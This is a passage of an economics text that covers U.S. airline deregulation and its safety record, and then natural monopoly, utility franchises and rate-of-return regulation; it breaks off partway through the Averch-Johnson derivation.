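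Much of the gap came from how the airlines used their planes. American Airlines put 121 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 55 percent of them, while PSA put in 158 and filled 60 percent. American therefore averaged 67 passengers per flight and PSA 95, so if both flights cost the same to operate, PSA's cost per passenger was about 30 percent lower. PSA's flights were more cramped, but passengers on the regulated route could not choose less space for a lower fare.

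Jordan found that the trunks filled a smaller share of their seats than the successful local airlines did, even on the same California routes, so high traffic alone does not explain the difference. Over twelve years the local airlines filled 71.2 percent of their seats, and the trunks filled 59.1 percent in coach class. The local airlines matched their timetables more closely to the times when people travelled.

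A harder objection is that PSA had a much simpler job. Before 1965 it never served more than five airports at once, while even the trunk with the fewest destinations served 37 cities in 1972. PSA produced 1.27 million seat-miles per employee in 1965, compared with 603,000 for the trunks, and some of that advantage came from flying one type of plane between a few large cities. Jordan blamed regulation for the trunks' more complicated job too, arguing that a closed industry forced each airline to provide many different services. That is plausible, but a national network would have needed connections and service to smaller cities under any regime, and the California figures can't show what those would have cost.

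Jordan's sample was also small. Reason's *Trends* (1973), a column in a libertarian magazine, acknowledged that he had used a "rather limited set of cases" and reported on broader work by the economist Theodore Keeler. Keeler built a model of airline costs that predicted fares on the unregulated routes to within about 3 percent, then applied it to 30 major interstate markets. Regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above estimated cost, with the largest gaps generally on longer routes. Keeler's result makes it unlikely that California was simply an unusual place to run an airline, at least for major routes.

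California's utilities commission gained power over airline entry in the middle of 1965, so Jordan's earlier figures are better evidence about open entry than the 1974 fares are. His figures also cover the years from 1949 to 1953, when many airlines entered and left the California market, much as Congress had feared in 1938. The survivors went on to offer frequent, cheap and generally profitable service. In Texas, Southwest Airlines started in 1971 under state rather than federal certification, and it too soon made money with low fares.

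### Fares and routes abroad

International routes had different limits. Two governments would sign a treaty naming the cities that airlines could serve and the airlines that could serve them, typically one from each country. Many of these treaties also divided the market by capping capacity or sharing revenue, which kept airlines from competing by adding flights, a practice that had reduced profits inside the United States.

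Airlines generally set international fares together through their trade body, the International Air Transport Association, and each airline's government had to approve the fares. No world regulator ran this system. The system was easier to maintain because almost every country except the United States relied on one or two state-owned airlines, so the government approving a fare often owned the airline charging it.

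Congress could not end such a regime alone. The United States signed its first "open skies" treaty, with the Netherlands, in 1992, fourteen years after it deregulated domestic fares. These treaties loosened the limits, and by early 2013 the United States had them with 107 partners. Most countries still restrict foreign ownership of their airlines, and outside the European Union they generally don't let a foreign airline carry passengers between two of their own cities.

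### The path to the 1978 Act

Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, notes that critics had suggested major reform as early as 1951. Little came of this for two decades. Travellers could easily see the benefits of regulation, such as frequent flights and half-empty cabins. It was harder to identify the people who didn't fly because of high fares. Levine thinks the California and Texas airlines were probably indispensable in persuading sceptics, because their passengers had actually paid the lower fares that were otherwise only theoretical.

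High inflation in the 1970s made lower prices politically attractive. Kennedy's hearings examined whether the Board's fares were too high, whether it had blocked entry and whether reform would hurt small communities. The large airlines, their unions and many small towns opposed deregulation. Congress deregulated the airlines anyway, which counts against the theory that the industry had obtained the 1938 Act for its own benefit and could keep it.

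The Board began to loosen its controls before Congress acted. Under John Robson, it approved discount fares and allowed more charters. Newcomers still had to justify their entry under the old procedure, but Alfred Kahn, who took over in 1977, shifted more of that burden to opponents of competition. The Board would ask airlines to "show cause" why it should not permit certain discounts or let any airline fly to an underused airport such as Newark or Chicago's Midway.

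Congress deregulated air freight first, in November 1977, because the cargo airlines wanted it and the passenger airlines did not resist. Federal Express immediately began buying jets seven times the size of its old ones, and its shipments grew by 38 percent in 1978, compared with 15 percent the year before. The disruption opponents had predicted did not happen, which made the passenger bill easier to pass.

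President Carter signed the passenger law in October 1978. Congress phased out the Board's control over entry and fares by January 1983 and moved its remaining antitrust powers to the Department of Justice. The safety rules stayed in force, and the accident record under them is a separate question from fares.

The Board had expected airlines to use profits from busy routes to cover losses on routes with few passengers, so nobody could easily see what the service cost. As a concession to small towns, Congress replaced this arrangement with an open subsidy for service to them. It meant the subsidy to be temporary, but political pressure has kept it in place.

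The early results for these towns were mixed. Graham and Kaplan, who defended deregulation in 1982 while working for the Board, reported that flights rose 30 percent in 72 small communities where commuter airlines had replaced the trunk and local airlines. Across 480 small airports, total departures fell 2 percent between 1978 and 1981. Flights from these airports to large hubs increased, but flights between small airports fell 18 percent.

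## Airline safety after routes and fares were freed

Congress removed the controls on airline entry and fares in 1978 but kept airworthiness rules, pilot licences and inspectors. The following years are therefore a fair test of what limits on competition add to safety regulation. If competition makes airlines cut precautions that passengers cannot see, the accident rate should have fallen more slowly than before or stopped falling. A larger share of accidents should also have had causes that airlines can prevent, such as worn equipment or badly trained pilots.

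Oster (2012) recalls in *Airline Safety After Deregulation* that the established airlines had long claimed to provide more safety than the rules required. This gave people a reason to expect that a fare war could tempt those airlines to drop to the legal minimum.

### Accident rates before and after 1978

Rose fitted a trend to accidents per million departures at large airlines from 1955 to 1977 and extended it past deregulation. The actual rates stayed close to the trend through 1990, and she found no statistically significant break. Rates in the last four years were slightly above the trend, which could have been chance.

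Supporters of deregulation often used a simpler comparison, between average accident counts before and after it. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie 1991) reports that major airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 a year from 1978 to 1990, although they flew far more in the later period. Rose's trend is the better test because this comparison doesn't separate the effect of deregulation from that of jet engines and other changes that had already made flying safer.

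The trend can also be read less favourably. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated Rose's regression with data up to 1996 and got the same result. But when he projected the 1960–1978 trend forward, accident rates after 1978 were well above it. They fell by 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s but by only 2.1 percent in the 1980s. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978.

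Passenger deaths per mile stayed on Savage's trend until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. The rate kept to that trend partly because the average trip grew from 825 to 990 miles after 1978. Most of the danger is in takeoff and landing, so longer trips can lower deaths per mile without making any flight safer.

The levelling-off is the best evidence that critics of deregulation have in the national figures. Savage attributes it to slow technological change, because airlines in 1996 were still flying many of the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s as in 1980, under much the same air traffic control system. He thinks it is a stretch to say that deregulation caused it. He is probably right, but the Civil Aeronautics Board had encouraged airlines to replace their planes early, so deregulation could have contributed.

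The causes of accidents are harder to reconcile with the critics' view. Rose reports that Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn classified accidents by the event that began each one. For the trunk and local airlines, the overall accident rate fell by 54 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85. The rate fell by 71 percent for accidents that began with equipment failure and by at least 54 percent for those that began with pilot error. If airlines had been skimping on mechanics and training, these two kinds of accident should have become a larger share of the total.

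Airlines did change their maintenance after deregulation. A study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, which Rose also reviews, found that engines went longer between repair shop visits but were no more likely to shut down. This suggests that some of the earlier maintenance had been unnecessary.

### New airlines and ValuJet

Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen domestic jet flight would die. According to Rose, they found that it fell by about two-thirds, from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on airlines that already existed in 1978, but 1 in 870,000 on 19 newer jet airlines. These figures imply that the newer airlines flew only about 5 percent of flights but raised the average risk by roughly 60 percent.

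Barnett and Higgins concluded that the risk would have been about 1 in 11.8 million without deregulation. McKenzie objects that this estimate assumes deregulation did not make the older airlines safer, even though it gave them more traffic and therefore more experience. The estimate also assumes that the Board, which was already loosening its controls, would have kept every newcomer out. The larger problem is that only three of the 19 newcomers had a fatal accident, and each had just one.

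Oster separates the newly founded airlines from those that had previously flown charters or routes within one state:

| Airlines | Years | Fatal accidents per million departures | Passenger deaths per million boardings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk and local | 1970–78 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Trunk and local | 1979–85 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Former charter and intrastate | 1970–78 | 5.89 | 12.47 |
| Former charter and intrastate | 1979–85 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
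| Newly founded | 1979–85 | 1.49 | 1.12 |

Most studies that count non-fatal as well as fatal accidents found newly founded airlines no less safe than established ones. One estimated their accident rate at about half that of established airlines, other things equal, perhaps because inspectors watched them more closely. New airlines look worse when only fatal accidents are counted, but there are fewer of those, and a single crash can greatly change the rate for such a small group.

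Evidence from the 1990s was less reassuring. Savage calculated that new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures between 1991 and 1995, compared with 5.05 at established ones. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found more incidents at jet airlines less than five years old. But the new airlines flew so little that Savage attributed only 1.3 extra deaths a year to them.

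ValuJet was one of these newcomers. In May 1996 a fire broke out on one of its DC-9s, and the plane crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the fire to oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had prepared improperly for shipment. It blamed the contractor, ValuJet for not supervising the contractor properly, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

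ValuJet suspended operations after reports of other maintenance irregularities, and senior FAA officials resigned or retired. By its own count, the GAO had criticised the FAA's inspections in 31 reports since 1985. The FAA also had a legal duty to promote aviation until Congress removed it after the crash. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, argued that this duty had led to a cosy relationship with the airlines.

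The old Board would almost certainly have kept ValuJet out of interstate service, so in that narrow sense entry control would have prevented the crash. But it would also have kept out airlines that operated safely. A regulator can instead limit how fast a new airline adds planes until inspectors have checked its mechanics and contractors. That would be a safety rule, because an airline that passed could keep growing.

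### Commuter airlines and car trips

The commuter airlines that replaced larger carriers in many small towns mostly flew small propeller planes. Savage estimates that in the late 1970s these airlines were at least six times as risky as large jet airlines.

Commuter airlines quickly became safer. Oster gives 2.65 passenger deaths per million boardings for 1970–78, 1.27 for 1979–85 and 0.38 for 1986–88. In 1978 the FAA had tightened its rules on commuter airlines' pilots, training, maintenance and equipment, in a project that began before deregulation and was unrelated to it. Savage gives more credit to larger planes with turboprop engines, which grew from 23 to 72 percent of the commuter fleet between 1978 and 1994.

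Oster's breakdown by size suggests that the rules mattered too. The twenty largest commuter airlines already did what the new rules required, and their death rate hardly changed between the first two periods, from 0.69 to 0.67. Among the airlines that had to change their practices, the rate fell from 3.27 to 1.21 at the next thirty and from 13.32 to 4.08 at the smallest, though the rates for small groups are again unreliable.

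The largest commuter airlines took over most of these routes and flew them more directly. Adjusting for takeoffs per trip, Rose estimates the risk on these routes at 0.87 deaths per million trips with large commuter airlines, compared with 0.60 on jets. Flying to and from small towns became less safe, but by much less than the industry averages suggested.

Savage roughly estimates that all the harmful effects of deregulation together cause 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air. He also estimates that deregulation prevents 200 to 300 road deaths a year, because cheaper and more frequent flights led people to fly instead of drive. The road estimate is uncertain. McKenzie reports one of nearly 1,700 deaths a year, which Rose finds implausibly high, and another of only 27, based on FAA assumptions. Even 27 is more than Savage's total for the air, but these deaths were avoided because people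 drove less, so they are not evidence about whether competition makes airlines careful.

### Poorer airlines and their accidents

The better evidence that competition could harm safety comes from individual airlines. In the 1990 study of 35 airlines, Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

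The effect grew when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so it is unlikely to be explained by some managers being good at both profits and safety. Her estimates for the smallest airlines in the sample imply 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents for the same rise in margin, while the largest showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to establish that difference firmly, but it was much clearer in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986.

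Rose found that airlines with lower profits had more accidents, but Savage points out that three-quarters of her data came from before deregulation. Richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner in the 1960s, which would produce the same pattern. When Rose split her data into ten-year periods before and after deregulation, lower profits were still associated with more accidents in both, but the estimates became too imprecise to be conclusive.

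Pilots also described pressure to break safety rules. In a 1986 survey by their union, which was not neutral about deregulation, 10 percent said airlines frequently pressed them to fly with more broken equipment than the rules allowed, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. Savage adds that pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say deregulation had harmed safety.

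Later researchers have mostly found some link between airlines' finances and their safety, but they disagree about what it is. Raghavan and Rhoades found more accidents at less profitable airlines, especially small regional ones. Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, he found the highest risk at airlines that were very close to their profit targets. Those far below target were safer, which doesn't fit well with the theory that financially desperate airlines neglect maintenance.

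Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, found in monthly data for the whole industry that accidents and incidents increased with fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. He concluded from employee reviews and records of safety violations that managers' decisions were a more likely cause than workers' stress.

Lower profits can cause accidents without noticeably changing the trend in national accident rates, because the effect is small compared with technical progress. In Rose's data, accident rates fell by about 7 percent a year. If deregulation had lowered every airline's margin by one standard deviation, the extra accidents would have offset about one year of that decline. Accident rates vary so much from year to year that Rose's trend test could easily have missed this. Airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy flew only about 12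 percent of departures in the mid-1990s. Savage attributes 2.5 extra deaths a year to financial stress.

The link between profit and safety supports limits on competition only if those limits make weak airlines more profitable, and the Board's controls had not reliably done that. Rose herself suggested that the FAA could use her results to decide which airlines needed more inspection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

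Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software acting on false readings from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. In a 2020 report on the plane's design and certification, the majority staff of the House transportation committee cited pressure on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient jet from Airbus. Boeing wanted to sell its new model quickly and to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew older 737s.

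This looks like a clear case of rivalry harming safety, but it's hard to see how an entry limit could have helped, because Boeing and Airbus were already the only two large makers of such planes. Boeing was also very profitable. An airline that bought Airbus planes might not return to Boeing for many years, so Boeing's problem was closer to a race than to a price war, and a race can be as intense between two firms as among ten.

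Airlines are expert buyers, but Boeing made the defect harder for them to find by leaving the software out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the committee found cases in which they had not passed safety concerns on to the agency. A monopoly manufacturer would not have been competing with Airbus, but it could still have saved money by checking its own work leniently. The MAX is therefore stronger evidence against delegated certification than for protected markets, although competition with Airbus probably made the weak checks more dangerous.

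Neither crash counts in the accident record of American airlines, because foreign airlines were flying the planes. That record is a good measure of how airlines behaved after 1978, but not of how manufacturers did.

### The record up to the 2025 Washington collision

American airlines later became very safe. According to an estimate in BYU's account of Madsen's research, someone who took a domestic flight every day would fly for 36,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash, or about 13 million flights. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. For almost sixteen years after that, no airline operating under the FAA's rules for large carriers had an accident that killed more than one passenger.

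On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport but did not act on it in time.

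The finding of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. It also cites air traffic controllers' heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, and the Army's failure to warn its pilots about errors in their altimeters. Government bodies with no competitors were responsible for most of these failures.

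Airline competition was among the contributing factors, through scheduling practices that strained the control tower. The government already limited scheduled traffic at Reagan National to 67 takeoffs and landings an hour. NTSB (2026) explains that some airlines bunched their flights at the ends of two-hour periods, and traffic at times reached 80 or more an hour. Investigators recommended a limit for every half hour, as at LaGuardia in New York. Such a cap restricts total flights at a crowded airport without requiring officials to control fares or protect an incumbent.

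The experience since 1978 is strong evidence that airlines could keep getting safer without protection from new rivals or lower fares. Safety rules stayed in force throughout, so it doesn't show that competition is harmless without them. The FAA also already had decades of crash investigations and a good idea of what to inspect. Free entry could have turned out much worse in an industry whose regulators had neither.

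## Natural monopoly and the exclusive utility franchise

American states gave electric utilities exclusive territories largely because two companies serving the same street would each need their own poles and wires, and a second set looked like a waste of money.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, states the test exactly. Let C(q) be what it costs any firm to produce an amount q, and let Q be the total that customers want. The market is a natural monopoly if

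C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

however two or more firms divide Q among them. Economists call a cost function with this property *subadditive*.

A market is always a natural monopoly if *economies of scale*, meaning that average cost falls as output grows, last until one firm serves everyone. If a network costs F to build and c for each unit it delivers, its average cost for q units is F/q + c, which falls with every extra unit. A second firm building its own network would add another F. The cost of one more unit stays at c. Some definitions of natural monopoly require this cost to fall too, which Joskow says is wrong.

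A firm can also remain a natural monopoly after its economies of scale have run out. In Joskow's example, C = 1 + q², so average cost is lowest at an output of 1 and rises from there. The two firms in this table share output equally, which is the cheapest way for them to split it:

| Total output | One firm's average cost | One firm's total cost | Two firms' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.13 |
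| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| 1.4 | 2.11 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

At an output of 1.2, a single firm is already past the point where its average cost is lowest. It can still produce that output for less than two firms could, because a second firm would add another fixed cost of 1. Two firms become cheaper once output passes √2 (about 1.41). The same technology can therefore create a natural monopoly in a small town but not in a large region.

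Joskow doesn't think this is enough to justify regulation. The industry must also have large, long-lived *sunk costs*, money that a firm cannot get back by leaving the market. If a rival could enter and leave without loss, the threat of entry would keep the monopolist's price close to cost. But an electric company's costs are largely sunk, because its network of wires has little use except to deliver electricity.

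### Wires and power stations

Local wires easily meet the test for natural monopoly, and density matters more than size for them. In Joskow's illustration, a gas distributor might gain nothing from growing beyond 3 million customers, but running a second company's pipes down the same streets would still be very costly. Separate companies can each be a natural monopoly in their own area, so the argument doesn't require one national company.

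Whether power stations are a natural monopoly has changed with technology. Thomas Edison's first stations used direct current and could deliver it only about a mile. Alternating current and high-voltage lines let one station serve a whole region, and larger steam turbines generated power more cheaply.

Combining customers whose demand peaked at different times also produced savings. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, describes how Samuel Insull extended his Chicago system from the suburbs, where demand peaked in winter, into the countryside, where it peaked in summer. Suppose a suburb needs 10 megawatts in winter and 6 in summer, and a farming district needs the reverse. Two separate companies must own 20 megawatts of plant between them, while a joint system needs only 16. But two companies could get the same saving by trading power over a connecting line, so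 this is a better argument for connecting systems than for merging them.

By the 1970s, making the largest plants bigger had mostly stopped lowering costs, and transmission lines had created markets many times larger than any one plant could serve. In the table's terms, demand had moved well past 1.41. Crocker and Masten (1996) observed in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* that independent firms were producing a growing share of the electricity.

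Defenders of the integrated utility can reply that a company owning both plants and wires can plan them together, so breaking it up might raise costs even if generation has no economies of scale of its own. This objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on how well separate companies can coordinate through contracts, which can't be judged from the cost of a power station alone.

### From overlapping franchises to state commissions

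Economists got the idea of natural monopoly from railroads. Charles Francis Adams, an early railroad regulator, wrote in 1870 that competition and the cheapest possible transport were "wholly incompatible" (quoted in McNish). The economist Henry C. Adams argued in 1887 that state control should extend to every industry with increasing returns. Two years later, Richard Ely called the telegraph and similar businesses "natural monopolies" and said the government should own them.

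Meanwhile, many cities were trying competition in electric lighting. An electric company needed a franchise, or permission from the city, to run wires along the streets. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cities often gave several companies overlapping franchises, hoping that competition would regulate them. Some competitors had no legal franchise at all. Residents objected to the tangle of overhead wires and to companies repeatedly digging up the streets. *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* quotes a similar complaint from 1938 about rival gas companies, which put "a double burden on the streets" and ended up in rate wars.

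Joskow describes these contests as wars of attrition. Two companies with wires already in place cut prices to little more than running costs until one gives up. Customers get cheap power for a while and then face a monopoly. New companies don't challenge the monopoly because they would first have to survive another price war. This happened repeatedly among early electric distributors, which fit Kahn's conditions for destructive competition much better than airlines did.

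Some cities, however, kept two competing electric utilities for decades, and the economist Walter Primeaux found lower average costs there than in comparable cities with a single utility. The pairs that lasted may have been unusual, but his finding suggests that competition can save more than the extra wires cost.

Insull proposed a different solution in June 1898, when he was president of both Chicago Edison and the industry's national association. "Acute competition necessarily frightens the investor," he told the association's convention, in a speech excerpted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*. He wanted each company to have exclusive control of its territory and, in return, to accept public control of its prices. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, explains that he expected the security of a monopoly to lower interest costs and therefore electricity rates.

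A utility with $100 million invested would save $3 million a year if it could raise money at 5 percent rather than 8. But part of that saving comes from moving risk to customers, who can't switch to another supplier if the company builds a plant nobody needs.

City franchises were hard to manage. Crocker and Masten summarise research by George Priest, who found that the contracts typically ran for 20 to 30 years and sometimes for 50. Companies wanted long terms before they would invest, but nobody could write prices and service standards that would still make sense decades later. Cities first tried more detailed contracts. When those failed, they wrote general ones and left the details to council committees or arbitrators, which was close to regulation by commission. Corruption in city government was another problem, as was the growth of utilities across city boundaries.

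Reformers such as the economist John Commons wanted expert state agencies to take over. Massachusetts had put gas companies under a state board in 1885 and added electric companies two years later. In 1907, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions with power over several kinds of utility, and by 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had commissions. *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996) attributes government's role to business and political opportunism rather than market failure.

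### The terms of the bargain

The state kept other companies from selling electricity in the utility's territory. In exchange, the utility had to file its prices with the commission, charge every eligible customer the filed price and get approval for any change. The commission set prices to cover the utility's costs plus a return on its investment.

Commissions also set standards of service and could order improvements. Without a service standard, a monopoly could have kept to a price limit and saved money by letting its equipment decay. Commissions also gained power over utilities' accounts and investment plans, though the early commissions had much less authority than later ones.

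Investors needed protection from the state as well as from rivals. Once a company had put up its wires, a commission could cut its prices to just above running costs, and the company would keep operating because it would lose more by leaving. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court said that regulated prices should therefore give investors the chance to earn about as much as they could on investments with similar risks, and enough for the company to maintain its credit and attract capital.

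The Court did not guarantee a profit. It upheld an order cutting Hope's annual revenue by about $3.6 million, and it judged the order by its overall effect rather than by the method the Federal Power Commission had used to calculate it. The decision left commissions broad discretion, but it did not let them please customers by denying a utility the revenue it needed.

### The duty to serve

A franchised utility had to serve everyone in its territory who met the terms of service, whereas an ordinary shop can run out of stock, close early or refuse to deliver to a remote house. Joskow traces this obligation to English common law, under which people in certain "common callings", such as innkeepers, had to provide adequate service at reasonable prices to everyone who wanted it.

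For an electric company, adequate service includes having enough equipment to meet demand on the hottest day of the year. A company in a competitive market might decide that a plant needed for only twenty hours a year wasn't worth building. A utility is legally required to meet that demand, so it must forecast growth and build in advance. If it doesn't, its regulator can order it to improve.

A common reliability standard makes sense because a customer willing to pay for a sturdier line can't buy one alone. Joskow notes that on a typical distribution network, the company controls supply by neighbourhood and cannot offer one household fewer blackouts than the house next door.

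An exclusive territory helps a utility pay for its duty to serve everyone. Suppose a utility has 75 customers in town who cost $40 a month each to serve and 25 on remote lines who cost $80. It breaks even by charging everyone $50. A rival without that duty could offer $45 in town and take those customers, leaving the utility with only the remote ones. Banning the rival prevents this. The government could instead let the rival in and openly subsidise the remote lines, as Congress later did for flights to small towns.

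The duty had limits too. Utilities' terms of service commonly exempt them from paying for losses from blackouts caused by their ordinary negligence, so a customer whose food spoils often has no claim. The duty also applied only within a utility's service territory. Most American farms still had no electricity in the mid-1930s, nearly thirty years after New York and Wisconsin set up their commissions.

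### Bidding for the monopoly

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz pointed out a gap in the case for regulation. Even if only one company should own the wires, many can compete for the right to own them. A city could award the franchise to whichever bidder promised the lowest price, and if enough companies bid independently, the price would be close to cost without a regulatory commission. Crocker and Masten note that Edwin Chadwick had proposed the same idea, "competition for the field", in 1859. He imagined contractors bidding to supply London's houses with water for a little over two pence a week.

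Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that franchise contracts awarded by auction would run into trouble afterwards. A bid on price alone gives little information about quality or reliability. A short contract discourages investment in equipment that will outlast it, while a long one must leave many future questions open. Someone then has to audit costs, adjust prices and settle disputes, which is much of what a regulator does. Reliability is especially at risk, because a company that may lose its franchise in two years has little reason to install a new transformer that will last for forty.

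His main example was cable television in Oakland, California. In 1970, the city invited bids for a 15-year franchise and promised it to the company that offered the lowest monthly fee for basic service. It left the price of additional service to later agreement. Disputes followed over price, quality and delays, and the city was unable or unwilling to replace the operator, even though the contract allowed termination.

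Later studies of cable were more favorable to Demsetz's argument. Robin Prager examined 92 Massachusetts communities and judged their experience "quite favorable", with adequate competition for most franchises and generally reasonable price increases. In her survey of 221 communities nationwide, however, more than a fifth reported major disputes, delays, poor quality or other problems. Mark Zupan found that only 7 of 3,516 communities had failed to renew with their existing operator, which could mean that cities were satisfied or that they were stuck. But when he compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises, only two of the six terms he examined differed significantly, so the incumbents don't seem to have exploited their position much.

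As Crocker and Masten point out, these studies don't compare bidding with regulation of the same service. There is some evidence from electricity itself. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that London Underground awarded a thirty-year contract to run its power network and avoided Oakland's problems. But London Underground is a single expert buyer that can watch its contractor closely, so it has an easier job than a city acting for thousands of households. American cities had struggled with long electric franchises before they turned to commissions.

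### Public and cooperative ownership

Governments could also own the utility, as Ely had wanted. City, state and federal utilities, such as the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, came to account for roughly 20 percent of American electricity. Rural customers formed cooperatives and borrowed from the federal Rural Electrification Administration to build lines that private companies had not found worthwhile.

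Neither arrangement has outside shareholders who profit from high prices or from skimping on maintenance. But both are usually still monopolies, and a city that owns its utility has to regulate itself. All three forms have survived, so an exclusive territory doesn't require a private company or a guaranteed return to investors.

### How far the idea reaches

Much of modern industry would qualify for regulated monopoly if falling average cost were enough to justify it. According to McNish, economists faced this problem by the 1910s and 1920s, when factories with high fixed costs had become normal. In 1912, Theodore Roosevelt campaigned on accepting large industrial combinations and regulating them much as a commission regulates a utility. He lost to Woodrow Wilson, who promised to regulate competition instead.

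In the 1930s, economists developed a better account of how large firms compete. Firms sell products that differ somewhat, so each can charge enough to cover its fixed costs without driving out the others. McNish finds that nobody has successfully added a new technology to the list of natural monopolies since then. He wants to revive the concept, but with five conditions:

- Economies of scale, or benefits from having more users, continue however large the service grows.
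- Competing versions of the product would be nearly identical.
- The service can operate separately from businesses that could be competitive.
- It has looked like a natural monopoly for a long time.
- The public interest is strong enough to justify the risks of regulation, which include entrenched inefficiency and slower innovation.

Local electric wires meet all five conditions. A modern power station fails the first, even though its electricity is identical to everyone else's. Most software easily passes the old cost test, because a program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, but it fails the second condition because programs usually differ enough for several to compete.

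## Rate-of-return regulation and overinvestment in reliability

State commissions set an exclusive utility's prices to cover its costs plus a return on its investment, a method called *rate-of-return regulation*. Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board spent much of their protected revenue on extra flights to compete with each other. An electric utility has no competitors, but it can earn more by owning more equipment, which may make the power supply more reliable, more expensive or both.

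### The revenue formula and a rate case

Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, set out the calculation. In slightly simplified form it is

R = O + D + T + s × B

R is the revenue the utility may collect in a year. O is its operating costs, such as fuel, wages and maintenance, D is depreciation and T is taxes. B is the *rate base*, the value of the utility's invested capital on which the regulator allows it to earn a return, and s is the allowed rate of return.

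The commission settles these numbers in a *rate case*, a public proceeding that resembles a trial. The utility presents its costs for a "test year", and consumer advocates, large customers and the commission's own staff dispute them. If the commission finds a cost unreasonable, it can stop the utility from passing it on to customers. Joskow gives the example of baseball tickets for the chief executive's family, but the sums can be far larger. In 2023 Georgia's commission disallowed $3.3 billion that a utility had spent on two nuclear reactors.

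A hypothetical utility has spent $150 million on equipment with a thirty-year life. Customers have paid back $50 million of this through depreciation, so the rate base is $100 million. Half of the money comes from lenders at 6 percent and half from shareholders. The utility asks for an 11 percent return for its shareholders, and the commission allows 10 percent.

| | Utility asks for | Commission allows |
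|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $31 million | $30 million |
| Depreciation | $5 million | $5 million |
| Taxes | $4 million | $4 million |
| Return on the $100 million rate base | 8.5%, or $8.5 million | 8%, or $8 million |
| Required revenue | $48.5 million | $47 million |

If the utility expects to sell 400 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 11.75 cents.

The shareholders' return causes the most argument because it has to be estimated, whereas a loan has a stated interest rate. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, examined American electricity and gas rate cases from 1980 to 2022. Commissions usually accepted the utility's figure for the cost of debt but cut the requested return on equity by about one percentage point.

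The rate base was once just as contentious. Early commissions tried to estimate the current value of a utility's assets, and some utilities traded assets back and forth at inflated prices to raise the figure. In 1923 Justice Louis Brandeis proposed using the original cost of prudent investments, minus depreciation. His approach had become the usual method by the end of the Second World War.

Under the Brandeis method, a utility earns less on an asset each year as it depreciates, and eventually earns nothing, even if the asset still works well. A utility that keeps an old transformer running through careful maintenance recovers only the cost of that maintenance, but if it buys a new transformer, it starts earning a return again.

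### Why the utility prefers capital

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out what a profit-seeking monopoly does when a regulator caps its rate of return. Their model leaves out depreciation and taxes. The firm uses capital K, which costs r per dollar, and labour L, which costs w per unit and can stand for all operating inputs. It chooses them to maximise

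π = R(K, L) − wL − rK

subject to the cap

R(K, L) − wL ≤ sK, where s is greater than r.

Here r is the *cost of capital*, the return that investors require. Write R_K for the extra revenue from one more unit of capital, and R_L for the extra revenue from one more unit of labour. Without the cap, the firm would add each input until it only just paid for itself, so R_K = r and R_L = w. When the cap binds, the conditions become

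R_L = w

R_K = r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

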